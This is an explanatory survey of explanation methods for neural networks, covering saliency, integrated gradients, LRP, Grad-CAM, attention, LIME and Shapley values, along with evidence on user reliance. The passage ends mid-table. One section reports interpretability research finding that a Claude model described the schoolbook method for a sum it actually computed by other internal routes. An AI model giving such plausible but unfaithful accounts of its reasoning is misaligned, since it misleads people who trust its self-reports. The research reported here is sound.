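# Explanation methods for deep neural networks and their value to domain experts

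## What it means to explain a neural network

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns a list of numbers, such as the pixels of an X-ray or the quantities in a recipe for concrete, into a prediction. Developers choose only the general form of the function. A training procedure then adjusts the numbers inside it until its outputs match a large set of known examples. A deep network passes its input through many steps and may contain millions or billions of these learned numbers. Explanation methods try to show what the network's predictions are based on. The people who might use these explanations include domain experts, such as radiologists, chemists and biologists, who know the subject a model deals with but may not know any machine learning.

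### A network with six weights

Suppose an engineer wants to predict the strength of concrete from two inputs, cement and water, on a scale where zero is the average mix. A very small network for the job could have two layers. The first layer contains two units. Each unit multiplies every input by a weight, adds up the products, and passes on the sum if it is positive and zero if it is not. The number it passes on is its activation. The second layer weighs the two activations and adds them into an output score, where a higher score means stronger concrete:

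- A = max(0, 2 × cement − 1 × water)
- B = max(0, −1 × cement + 1 × water)
- score = 1 × A − 3 × B

For a mix with cement at 1 and water at 0.5, unit A has an activation of 1.5, unit B has an activation of 0, and the score is 1.5. The engineer may ask how much the water matters. One answer is the gradient, which gives, for each input, the rate at which the score changes when only that input changes. Here it is +2 for cement and −1 for water, so an extra 0.1 of water lowers the score by 0.1. If the water is raised to 1.5, both units have an activation of 0.5, the score falls to −1, and the gradient becomes +5 for cement and −4 for water. An extra 0.1 of water then lowers the score by 0.4, even though the weights have not changed.

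A linear model, which only adds up weighted inputs, would not behave this way. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) points out that the size of a weight in such a model is the importance of its input. A person can therefore read the model directly. A network loses this property once its units switch on and off. A single weight in a network also means little on its own, because doubling both weights that lead into unit A and halving the weight that leads out of it leaves every prediction the same.

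A patient reader can work out everything a network with six weights does. In networks with millions of parameters, nobody can predict the net result of all the interacting parts in advance, as Ras, van Gerven and Haselager (2018) note in *Explanation Methods in Deep Learning*. Looking at activations instead of weights gives limited help. According to *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), the neurons (units) of language models typically perform many seemingly unrelated functions, so an active neuron does not point to any one idea. Gradients can also be unstable in deep networks. In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020) fed an image network successive video frames of an athlete lifting a barbell, and the gradient of the "barbell" score changed much faster than the score itself. Anthropic, which trains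 the Claude models, writes in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that the strategies these models learn are "inscrutable" even to their developers.

### Kinds of explanation

A post-hoc explanation is computed from a network after training. Samek and colleagues give an example using a two-layer network that predicts the strength of concrete from eight inputs. For one sample with a low predicted strength, they took the difference between each input and its value in a reference sample, called the baseline, and multiplied it by the slope of the predicted strength with respect to that input. The result is an attribution, a set of scores for how much each input contributed to one prediction. Low cement and below-average age lowered this prediction, and a large quantity of blast furnace slag partly offset them. Readers can only make sense of an attribution if they understand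 its inputs, and "superplasticizer", unlike "water", may mean something only to a specialist. This is one reason domain experts can get more out of an attribution than other readers.

An intrinsic explanation comes from the network's own design, because the prediction has to pass through parts that people can read. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, adapted a network of this kind to estimate the age of a fetus from an ultrasound image. The network bases its estimate on comparisons between the new image and parts of its training images, so a sonographer can look at the same images. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, treat the truth of such explanations as a claim that still needs checking, even though they are built into the network. Their example is attention, a mechanism in language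 networks that sets how strongly each word counts. Some researchers took it for a built-in explanation until others cast doubt on it.

Post-hoc and intrinsic explanations can each be local or global. The concrete attribution is local because it covers one sample. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour over all inputs, for instance with a short list of rules that approximates the model. Global explanations are convenient but tend to be less exact. In the six-weight network, a slope of −1 for water is correct for the first mix but wrong for the second, so no single slope is right for both. Ras and colleagues likewise say that extracted rules covering one input and its neighbourhood follow the network more closely than rules covering all inputs.

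### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation's faithfulness is how closely it matches what the network computes, and its plausibility is how right it looks to a person. An explanation can have either quality without the other.

Lindsey and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from October 2024, added 36 and 59. The model answered 95. When asked how it got there, it wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens, as people learn to do at school. Internally, however, one pathway produced a rough size for the sum, near 92, while another combined "ends in 6" with "ends in 9" to get "ends in 5". Together, the two gave 95. The researchers traced these pathways in a more readable substitute that only approximates the network, so they also intervened on the original. In a text where the model had to complete the publication year of a journal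 article, they swapped the "6 plus 9" component for a "9 plus 9" component, and the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. They think the model learned to explain sums from the explanations in its training text, separately from how it learned to do them.

The stakes are low when explaining how a model adds two numbers. They are higher in Jacovi and Goldberg's example of a judge who sees a model's prediction about whether a defendant will reoffend and believes the explanation that comes with it. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind here because, unlike one that looks odd, it gives the judge no reason to question it.

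An explanation can help people without being faithful to how the network works. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would find the punctuation unconvincing, reject those predictions and make better decisions, even though every highlight would misrepresent how the network made its prediction. Researchers therefore test faithfulness on the network itself rather than asking people whether an explanation looks right. Jacovi and Goldberg expect no method to pass such tests perfectly, since any explanation simplifies, so they call for measuring degrees of faithfulness instead of classifying explanations as faithful or not.

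### Trust, reliance and better decisions

Research on the users of explanations has often assumed that a good explanation raises trust. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), a survey of such studies, argues that this neglects how an explanation could also show that a prediction is wrong.

Trust is an attitude, the user's expectation that the model will help in an uncertain situation. Reliance is behaviour, measured by how far the model's advice changes the user's decision. The two do not always match. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) mentions people who have to rely on a system they do not trust highly. Appropriate reliance means following the model when its judgement is better than the user's, and not otherwise. For a yes-or-no question, this means accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice. Accepting wrong advice is over-reliance,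 and rejecting right advice is under-reliance.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) shows why these distinctions matter. In its experiment, 240 people judged whether the prices in used-car listings were reasonable, with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. One group of 60 saw only the advice. Another 60 also saw what the AI concluded from the photographs alone and from the specifications alone, with a written explanation for each conclusion. The table shows how each of these two groups' decisions were distributed, as shares of the group's total, with the advice-only group first.

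| | Person followed the advice | Person overrode the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice was right** | Correct decision: 50.8% → 58.0% | Under-reliance: 24.2% → 17.0% |
| **Advice was wrong** | Over-reliance: 14.1% → 16.1% | Correct decision: 10.9% → 8.9% |

The group with the fuller display made more correct decisions, 66.9% against 61.8%, because it accepted the AI's advice more often, whether that advice was right or wrong. It accepted 77.4% of the right advice, up from 67.8%, and rejected 35.4% of the wrong advice, down from 43.8%. The second change could be due to chance, but there is no sign that people became better at spotting mistakes. To the extent that greater trust guides behaviour, it leads people to accept more advice, and whether that helps depends on how often the advice is right. If the same rates held for an AI that is right half the time, both groups would make about 56%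 of decisions correctly. With an AI that is right a quarter of the time, the fuller display would lower correct decisions from about 50% to 46%. In the actual experiment, a person who accepted all the advice without reading anything could have expected to score 75%, well above either group.

These were ordinary car buyers, since the study excluded dealers and appraisers. They saw the advice before giving any answer, so "followed" includes people who would have reached the same verdict unaided. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses a stricter scheme that starts from the person's first answer and defines over-reliance as giving up a correct answer for wrong advice. Studies with clinicians turn such schemes into numerical scores. However, 20 of the 22 experiments on appropriate reliance that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used novices rather than experts.

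### Three uses that need different evidence

A doctor with one scan and one prediction has to decide whether to accept the prediction. The explanation should be faithful to how the network made its prediction for this patient, and it should help the doctor tell right predictions from wrong ones. Only a comparison of doctors' decisions with and without the explanation can establish whether it helps them do this. Doctors saying they found the explanation helpful is much weaker evidence.

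Someone looking for faults in a model examines many predictions, usually to find a shortcut, which is a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but is unconnected to the real question. Samek and colleagues give the example of tissue images in which flaws in image quality happen to correlate with the diagnosis. The most useful explanations for this purpose are those that look wrong, and they need only raise a suspicion that somebody can then check. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) treats debugging as a separate decision problem and measures success by how accurately the repaired model performs on new data, not by how the explanation affected anyone's trust. Biecek and Samek (2024), in *Position: Explain to Question not to Justify*, argue that researchers have given this kind of work less attention than explanations for end users.

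A chemist or biologist may care little about the model itself and want to know what it has learned about molecules or cells. Craven and Shavlik suggested in the 1990s, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, that a learning system might discover relationships in the data whose importance nobody had recognised. This use of explanation needs the strongest evidence, because the explanation has to be faithful to the network and the pattern it describes also has to hold in the world. If the network has learned a shortcut, even a perfectly faithful explanation teaches the chemist only about the dataset. Confirmation has to come from outside the model, for instance from an experiment or, in mathematics, a proof.

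### From rules to features

Researchers have tried to interpret neural networks for about as long as they have been able to train them well. When Rumelhart and colleagues published backpropagation, the method that computes gradients for training, in 1986, they also inspected every weight and activation of their small network. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) describes this as arguably the first study of a network's internal mechanism. In the 1990s researchers tried to extract rules from trained networks. Craven and Shavlik's program, TREPAN, queried a network and built a decision tree to imitate its answers. On a heart-disease dataset the tree agreed with the network on 94.1% of test cases. Those networks had one hidden layer of at most 40 units, and rule extraction failed on larger ones because it produced too many rules to read. After large image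 networks appeared in 2012, researchers turned to methods that were quick to compute. Simonyan and colleagues computed the gradient of a class score with respect to each pixel and displayed the result as a heatmap, or saliency map, and many other kinds of heatmap followed through the 2010s. From about 2017 other researchers began to force individual neurons on or off and observe the effect on the output. Much current work studies features, which are patterns of internal activity that often correspond to a recognisable idea and need not match single neurons. By mid-2024, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), researchers could extract features from models with billions of parameters. They used sparse autoencoders, which are second networks that rewrite a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary.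 Researchers don't yet know whether such methods can give a complete account of a model.

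## Tracing a prediction back through the network to its inputs

Backpropagation computes gradients backwards through a network, from the output to the weights. It can continue to the inputs, so finding the gradients of a prediction with respect to its inputs takes little computation. Gradient saliency displays these gradients almost unaltered. Later methods keep the backward pass but change the values it propagates.

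### Gradient saliency and saturation

A colour pixel has three gradients, one per channel, and the saliency maps of Simonyan and colleagues show the size of the largest but not its sign. Making a highlighted pixel lighter might therefore raise or lower the score. The pixels that need the smallest change to move the score ought to lie on the object, and to some extent they did. In a 2013 competition, the researchers used their maps to draw boxes around objects. All five of their guesses were wrong for 46.4% of the test images, compared with 29.9% for the winning entry, which, unlike theirs, was trained on images with the objects' positions marked.

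A gradient describes what would happen if a pixel changed slightly. Someone who asks why a scan received a high score usually wants to know what raised it, which is a different question. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show the gap with a network that has a single input:

f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

Suppose a network has a single input, x, and its score rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so gradient saliency gives x no importance, even though x raised the score from 0 to 1. A common variant multiplies each gradient by the value of its input, which here also gives 0. This problem, called saturation, can arise whenever an image contains more than enough evidence for a class, because no small change to the image then affects the score much.

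### Integrated gradients

The remedy that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, integrated gradients, averages the gradient over the whole route from a baseline x′ to the input x. The attribution of input i is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dt

The integral is the average gradient along the straight line between the two points, and the factor in front is the change in input i between them. In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second half, so it averages 0.5. Multiplying by the change of 2 gives 1, which equals the rise in the score.

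The attributions always add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. In practice, a program approximates the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points. The user can check that the attributions add up to something close to the difference in scores, and add points if they do not. Completeness also lets a chemist read attributions as shares of a prediction. In a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a biological target, pairs of bonded atoms accounted for 46% of one molecule's score and all other pairs for −3%. In a related network, atoms of the same molecule received identical attributions even though they had different neighbours, and the researchers traced this to a flaw in the network's design.

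### The choice of baseline

In the small concrete network described earlier, the attributions depend heavily on the baseline. The wetter mix has cement at 1, water at 1.5 and a score of −1. Measured from the average mix, where both inputs and the score are 0, integrated gradients gives cement +5 and water −6. Measured from the drier mix, which has the same cement, water at 0.5 and a score of 1.5, it gives cement 0 and water −2.5. Each pair sums to the difference in score from its baseline. The first pair explains why the mix is weaker than an average one, and the second why it is weaker than the drier one, so an engineer needs to know the baseline to interpret either.

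For images, the usual baseline is black. Since the formula multiplies by the distance from the baseline, a black pixel receives an attribution of zero whatever the network does with it. This is a problem for chest X-rays, where air looks dark and a dark area can be a sign of a collapsed lung. Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline that scores near zero and contains no signal. A near-zero score is not enough, because someone could imperceptibly alter a picture of a microscope so that its "elephant" score is zero, and using that picture as the baseline would produce attributions that partly reflect the microscope. For text, they use a vector of zeros, which corresponds to no word.

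*Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019) called the selection of a baseline an open research question. It was still open in 2025, when Arras, Puri and colleagues left integrated gradients out of their comparison in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, partly because users can't tell which baseline is best unless they already know the right explanation. A variant called expected gradients avoids choosing a single baseline by averaging over many, so it explains how an input differs from a collection of other inputs.

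Sundararajan and colleagues arrived at their formula by listing properties that any attribution should have, because they could not find an experiment that would distinguish a faulty method from a faulty model. One property, implementation invariance, requires two networks with the same output for every input to get the same attributions. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) note that others found counterexamples to the original claims that the method is unique. They prove that integrated gradients is the only method of its class to satisfy certain other sets of properties.

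Such proofs only help if one accepts the properties. Suppose a score is the smaller of two inputs, which rise from 0 to 1 and from 0 to 3. Integrated gradients credits the first input with the whole increase, while Shapley values, a rule from game theory, split it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues themselves call a preference between the two "somewhat subjective". *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) discusses a result by Bilodeau and colleagues that covers every method that is complete and linear, where linear means that the attributions for a sum of two networks are the sum of their attributions. For some models, such a method can fail to beat random guessing at inferring how the model would respond to local changes in the input, so attributions that add up correctly may still mislead someone who wants to know what to change.

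*Explainability for Fault Detection System in Chemical Processes* (Gravanis, Kyriakou and colleagues, 2026) compares integrated gradients with SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, on a network that detects faults in a simulated chemical plant. For most faults, the two methods identified the same variables. For example, when the temperature of the reactor's cooling water varied, both identified the reactor temperature, the cooling water's outlet temperature and the cooling valve. When the composition of a feed stream varied, integrated gradients again identified the reactor's cooling, while SHAP identified the compressor and the separator's cooling water. The researchers thought SHAP was more informative here because its variables deviated further from normal. But a variable can deviate without affecting the network's prediction, so the network may have used the variables that integrated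 gradients identified.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation and DeepLIFT

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) treats the output score as relevance and divides it among the neurons of the layer below, and so on down to the network's inputs. Each neuron's relevance is divided among its inputs in proportion to their contributions to its activation. A contribution is the input's own activation times the weight of the connection. For example, if a neuron has a relevance of 0.8 and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1, they receive 0.6 and 0.2. A neuron that feeds several others adds up the relevance it receives from each. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, apart from what goes to the constant terms in the network.

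When contributions with opposite signs nearly cancel, dividing in proportion to them produces very large values. If the contributions are 3 and −2.9, they add up to only 0.1, and dividing 0.8 in proportion gives 24 and −23.2. LRP therefore has several rules for different layers. One adds a small number to the denominator. Another, which Samek and colleagues recommend for the lower layers of image networks, gives extra weight to positive contributions. If positive contributions count double, the same inputs receive about 1.55 and −0.75. LRP users don't have to choose a baseline, but they do have to choose rules, and this choice also changes the heatmap.

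*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) introduced DeepLIFT, which runs the network on both a baseline and the input, then passes the differences backward. In the saturation example, the input to the unit max(0, 1 − x) falls by 2, from 1 at the baseline to −1, while its output falls from 1 to 0. According to *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023), DeepLIFT's simpler rule uses the ratio of these differences, here one half, where ordinary backpropagation would use the gradient of 0. The change in x therefore contributes half of −2, or −1, to the unit's output. Since the score is 1 minus that output, DeepLIFT assigns x a contribution of +1. Integrated gradients gives the same answer but needs many backward passes.

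Sundararajan and colleagues built two networks that always produce the same output, and the shortcut led both DeepLIFT and LRP to give them different attributions. A chemist could retrain a model, get the same predictions for every molecule, and see a different explanation.

### SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM

Gradients in deep networks can change abruptly between nearly identical images, as in the barbell video described earlier. To reduce this effect, *SmoothGrad* (2017) makes noisy copies of the image, computes a gradient map for each and averages the maps. The standard deviation of the noise is usually 10 to 20% of the range of pixel values, according to *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021). The same averaging can be applied to integrated gradients. The averaged maps look more coherent, which makes them more plausible but is little evidence that they are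 faithful. *AdaptGrad* (2024) points out that some noisy copies contain values no real image could have, which adds new noise to the map. Averaging also doesn't solve saturation. At x = 2 in the earlier example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.4 moves only about 0.6% of the copies below 1, where the gradient is not zero, so the average gradient is 0.006.

Grad-CAM gives up fine detail. It works on convolutional networks, which scan an image for learned patterns and record in a grid, called a feature map, how strongly each pattern appears at each position. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, take the feature maps from the last such layer and combine them in two steps:

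- αₖ = (1/Z) × Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)
- L(i, j) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ × Aₖ(i, j))

Here y is the class score, Aₖ(i, j) is the value of feature map k at position (i, j), and Z is the number of positions. The first step averages the gradient over each map to get that map's weight. The second adds up the weighted maps and replaces negative totals with zero. If two maps have weights 0.5 and −1, a position where their values are 4 and 1 gets 2 − 1 = 1. A position with values 1 and 3 gets 0.5 − 3 = −2.5, which becomes 0, so the heatmap leaves out evidence against the class.

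In the networks Selvaraju and colleagues used, the grid had 14 × 14 positions, so each cell covers a square 16 pixels wide in a 224 × 224 pixel image. The map is coarse, but it depends clearly on the class. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, the "cat" and "dog" maps each cover the correct animal, whereas pixel-level gradient maps for the two classes look nearly the same. Boxes drawn from Grad-CAM were wrong for 56.5% of images on the first guess, compared with 61.1% for gradient saliency on the same network.

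### Cost and range of use

| Method | Computation for one explanation | Networks | The user chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | One forward and one backward pass | Any with gradients | Nothing further |
| SmoothGrad | One backward pass per noisy copy | Any with gradients | Amount of noise, number of copies |
| Integrated gradients | Usually 20 to 300 backward passes | Any with gradients | Baseline |
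| LRP | One forward and one modified backward pass | Those whose layers all have a rule | Rule for each layer |
| DeepLIFT | Forward passes for input and baseline, one modified backward pass | Those whose layers all have a rule | Baseline and rule |
| Grad-CAM | One forward and part of a backward pass | Convolutional | Layer |

Samek and colleagues timed two of these methods on VGG-16, an image network with a simple sequence of layers. LRP produced 204 explanations per second, while integrated gradients, which evaluated the network 25 times for each explanation, produced 5.8. All the methods need access to the network's internals, so they can't be used on a commercial model that returns only its predictions. LRP has also needed new code for each new kind of layer. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) reduces this work by running LRP on the record of basic operations that deep-learning software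 already keeps for computing gradients.

### Where the evidence lies, but not what it is

In an example from Selvaraju and colleagues, a network labelled an animal "tiger cat". Grad-CAM's heatmap located the cat easily but did not show why the network chose this kind of cat. Multiplying the heatmap by a detailed gradient map brought out stripes, pointed ears and eyes. The bright pixels would fit a network that responds to the colour or texture of the fur as well as one that recognises stripes, though a viewer will naturally conclude that the network recognises stripes.

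Sundararajan and colleagues met the same limit with a network that grades diabetic eye disease. The attributions were positive around the edges of retinal lesions and negative inside them, so the researchers inferred that the network focuses on the boundary. An eye specialist would want to know whether it responds to the boundary's sharpness, shape or contrast with the background, but the heatmap doesn't show which. A heatmap can also hide a mistake if the network uses the right part of a lung but misclassifies what is there. Position is more informative in a DNA sequence, where each position holds a known letter.

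Separate scores for each pixel also cannot show that one spot matters only when another is present, and Sundararajan and colleagues say that their method does not address such interactions. Some heatmaps may not depend on what the network has learned, so *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends sanity checks for every image method.

### Attention maps

For transformers, the networks behind current language models, an attention map seems to offer a better explanation than a heatmap computed after the prediction. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In an attention step, it updates its representation of one token with a weighted average of vectors derived from the tokens it can attend to. The weights are positive and add up to 1. An attention map displays these weights, and because the network already computes them, making the map takes almost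 no extra computation.

The weights in an attention map are the exact values the network uses. The main argument against attention maps is that these weights are only one part of the computation. A token with a weight of 0.9 whose vector would add 0.1 to the score contributes 0.09, while a token with a weight of 0.1 whose vector would add 5 contributes 0.5. The map makes the first token look nine times as important, though it contributes less than a fifth as much. Information also reaches the output by routes that bypass attention. And the weights are the same whichever possible output one asks about, so they cannot show why the model produced one answer rather than another.

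*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) argued against treating attention weights as faithful explanations, and Wiegreffe and Pinter then identified conditions under which the weights can be informative. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested attention rollout, which multiplies the weights of successive layers to trace attention back to the input. It compared rollout's scores with the effect of removing each token in turn. On two sets of film reviews the correlations were 0.08 and 0.04, where 1 would be perfect agreement. An attention map is best read as an accurate record of where one step drew its information, but only weak evidence of what the prediction depended on.

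### Attribution for transformers since 2025

LRP needs special rules for attention, because attention multiplies weights by vectors and both depend on the input. An older version of LRP treats the weights as constants and gives all the relevance to the vectors. AttnLRP, from 2024, splits the relevance equally between the two. Equal splitting can give different results depending on the order of multiplication, as You and colleagues show with the product 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. If a network multiplies 2 by 3 first, the three inputs get 6, 6 and 12. If it multiplies 3 by 4 first, they get 12, 6 and 6. The function is the same in both cases, and setting any one input to zero lowers the result by 24.

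Arras and colleagues tested these methods on about 29,000 sentences in which a model had to choose between a singular and a plural verb. They counted how often the verb's subject was among the two tokens with the highest scores. ALTI-Logit, in the table below, divides the score among the layers' outputs and traces the attention part back to the tokens.

| | BERT base | GPT-2 small | Llama 3.2 1B |
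|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 77.5% | 70.5% | 88.4% |
| LRP, older rules | 68.8% | 73.8% | 69.0% |
| ALTI-Logit | not tested | 86.7% | 69.0% |
| Gradient | 77.5% | 59.2% | 28.3% |
| Gradient × input | 29.2% | 26.2% | 36.5% |
| Random scores | 8.0% | 27.7% | 24.1% |

The plain gradient ties for first place on BERT but is barely better than chance on Llama. Arras and colleagues could not explain why the ranking of methods changes between models with similar parts. Their test also assumes that when a model picks the right verb, it does so by using the subject, which is likely but not certain.

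The ranking also depends on the test, so no single method can yet be called the best for transformers. Using BERT and one of the film review datasets, You et al. found that scores from the older LRP rules had a correlation of 0.52 with the effect of removing single tokens, compared with 0.22 for AttnLRP and −0.05 for integrated gradients. When they removed tokens cumulatively, in order of importance, AttnLRP did slightly better than the older rules.

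In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used AttnLRP to study why small language models preferred a wrong token to one that would have corrected the answer. In one case, a model wrote a comma after the user had forbidden them. The heatmap showed that the word "commas" in the instruction had not counted against the comma, whereas in a larger model it had. The researchers could see a reason in the heatmap for most mistakes in instruction following, coding and tasks with software tools, but many errors in mathematics stayed unexplained, even after they also traced relevance between layers. These judgements came from people reading heatmaps, but a further test supports them. Masking the highest-scoring tokens reversed the model's preference after about two tokens on average. The study covers only mistakes with a clear first wrong token and a replacement that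 repairs the answer, which made up 17% to 41% of failures, depending on the benchmark.

Other recent work attributes predictions to parts of the network instead of to words. The method of Arora and colleagues learns a ranking of internal components. At each training step it picks a number at random, leaves roughly that many of the top-ranked components unchanged, and replaces the values of the rest with those from a contrasting input. It then adjusts the ranking to better preserve the original answer. The method scored 5.6 on a public benchmark of this task, against 1.95 for the next best entry, and beat integrated gradients and AttnLRP in the researchers' own tests. But it needs a training run for each task, and its ranking describes the task as a whole, not individual predictions. Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) prioritize speed in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*. Their method scores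 all components in one forward and one backward pass and needs no contrasting input.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* still calls attribution for large language models "largely an open problem". Gradients take a lot of computation in a model with a trillion parameters, and it is unclear whether an explanation should score tokens, phrases or whole documents. The same prompt can also produce different answers on different runs, so an explanation of one answer may not apply to the next.

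## Changing the input and watching the prediction

A hospital that licenses a commercial model may have no access to its gradients, but it can still alter part of a scan and see whether the prediction changes. Explanation methods that work this way need only a model's inputs and outputs, so they also work on models that have no gradients, such as collections of decision trees. However, they need many predictions for each explanation, and the result depends on what the user replaces the removed part with.

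### Occlusion

The simplest of these methods, occlusion, covers one part of the input at a time. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across photographs and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "Pomeranian" fell sharply when the square hid the dog's face, and the most probable label became "tennis ball". In another picture, the most active pattern in an upper layer responded to the lettering on a car, but the probability of the correct class fell most when the square covered a wheel. A prediction may therefore not depend mainly on the most active pattern.

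The grey square is part of the network's input, so the network may react to the square's colour or edges. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes a version that fills the square with random pixels, which lowers the risk of accidentally adding a new feature.

Removing one feature at a time also gives misleading totals when features work together. Suppose a model's flu score is 0.1 for a patient with neither fever nor cough, 0.3 with fever alone, 0.2 with cough alone and 0.8 with both. For a patient with both symptoms, removing the fever lowers the score by 0.6 and removing the cough lowers it by 0.5. These add up to 1.1, although the two symptoms raised the score by only 0.7. Part of that rise comes from the combination, and occlusion counts this part twice. If instead either feature alone would be enough, removing just one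 changes nothing, so both look irrelevant.

### LIME

LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", removes many random combinations of parts and summarises the results with a simple model. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe these steps:

1. Divide the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of similar pixels in an image.
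2. Make many copies of the input, each without a random selection of its parts. In an image, LIME turns the missing patches grey.
3. Get the model's prediction for every copy.
4. Give more weight to copies that are closer to the original.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts the score from the presence or absence of a few parts. Its coefficients are the explanation.

In mathematical terms, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

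Σ πₓ(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g)

Here f is the original model, z is one of the copies, and z′ lists the parts that z still contains. The weight πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²) shrinks as the distance D between the copy and the original input x grows. Ω(g) is a penalty for the complexity of g, for which Ribeiro and colleagues used a fixed limit on the number of parts, such as ten patches of an image.

The user has to choose the width σ, which determines how quickly the weights shrink. In the flu example, suppose a copy that lacks one symptom gets a third of the original's weight, and the copy that lacks both gets a ninth. The best linear model then gives fever a coefficient of 0.5 and cough 0.4. With a much smaller width, the coefficients approach the occlusion results of 0.6 and 0.5, and with a very large one, 0.4 and 0.3.

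Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "atheism" with 94% accuracy. For one message, LIME highlighted the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. A person who doesn't know machine learning can see from the highlighted words that something is wrong with the classifier.

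The method can only find what its parts can express. If a model labels sepia photographs as "retro", no selection of patches will reveal this, because every patch is sepia. A linear model may also fit badly even close to the original input, though a user can measure and report the fit. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) adds that the copies are random, so the explanation is itself somewhat uncertain. Using enough copies reduces this uncertainty but takes longer. In 2016, explaining one prediction of Google's Inception image network took about ten minutes.

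### Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values divide a joint payoff among the players of a game. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work that day. An employee's Shapley value is the average increase in profit when that employee joins those already there, across every order in which the staff could arrive. To explain a prediction, one treats the features as the employees and the score as the profit.

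In the flu example there are two possible orders. If fever comes first, it adds 0.2 and cough then adds 0.5. If cough comes first, it adds 0.1 and fever then adds 0.6. Fever therefore receives (0.2 + 0.6)/2 = 0.4 and cough receives (0.5 + 0.1)/2 = 0.3. Together they make 0.7, exactly the rise in the score. For n features, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

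The sum runs over every set S of the other features, |S| is the number of features in the set, and v(S) is the score when only those features are present. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. The same four scores thus lead to three different explanations:

| | Fever | Cough | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| LIME, with the weights above | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
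| Shapley values | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, support the last row by showing that, once the user has chosen how to remove features, any other way of dividing up the score breaks at least one of two rules. The attributions must add up to the prediction, and a feature's attribution must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much in every combination of features.

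Calculating exact Shapley values requires a score for every combination of features, and n features have 2ⁿ combinations. The flu model needs four scores, a model with 20 features needs about a million, and an image with 50 patches needs about 10¹⁵. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes exact calculation as generally infeasible beyond 20 features. Each score may also be an average over many predictions, depending on the method used to remove features.

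SHAP is the name of Lundberg and Lee's framework and of a popular software package that approximates these values. One approach draws random orders and averages over those alone, so four times as many orders roughly halve the typical error. Kernel SHAP instead fits a linear model to a sample of combinations, as LIME does, but with the weight

(n − 1) / [C(n, k) × k × (n − k)]

for a combination of k features, where C(n, k) is the number of such combinations. The weight is infinite when all features are present or all are absent, so the linear model has to match those two scores exactly. For the flu model it must give 0.1 and 0.8, and the closest it can then come to the other two scores is with coefficients of 0.4 and 0.3. Lundberg and Lee proved that this weighting always yields the Shapley values if the fit includes every combination. There are faster versions for people who have access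 to the model. TreeSHAP computes exact values for collections of decision trees, and Deep SHAP combines Shapley values with the backward pass of DeepLIFT but is only approximate.

### What it means to remove a feature

A model normally needs a value for every input, so "removing" a patient's blood pressure means replacing it with something else. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) treats the choice of replacement as separate from the choice of how to summarise the effects, and the three usual replacements measure different things.

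| Replacement for the missing feature | Question | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline: one fixed value | Why does this prediction differ from the one for the baseline? | A neutral value may not exist |
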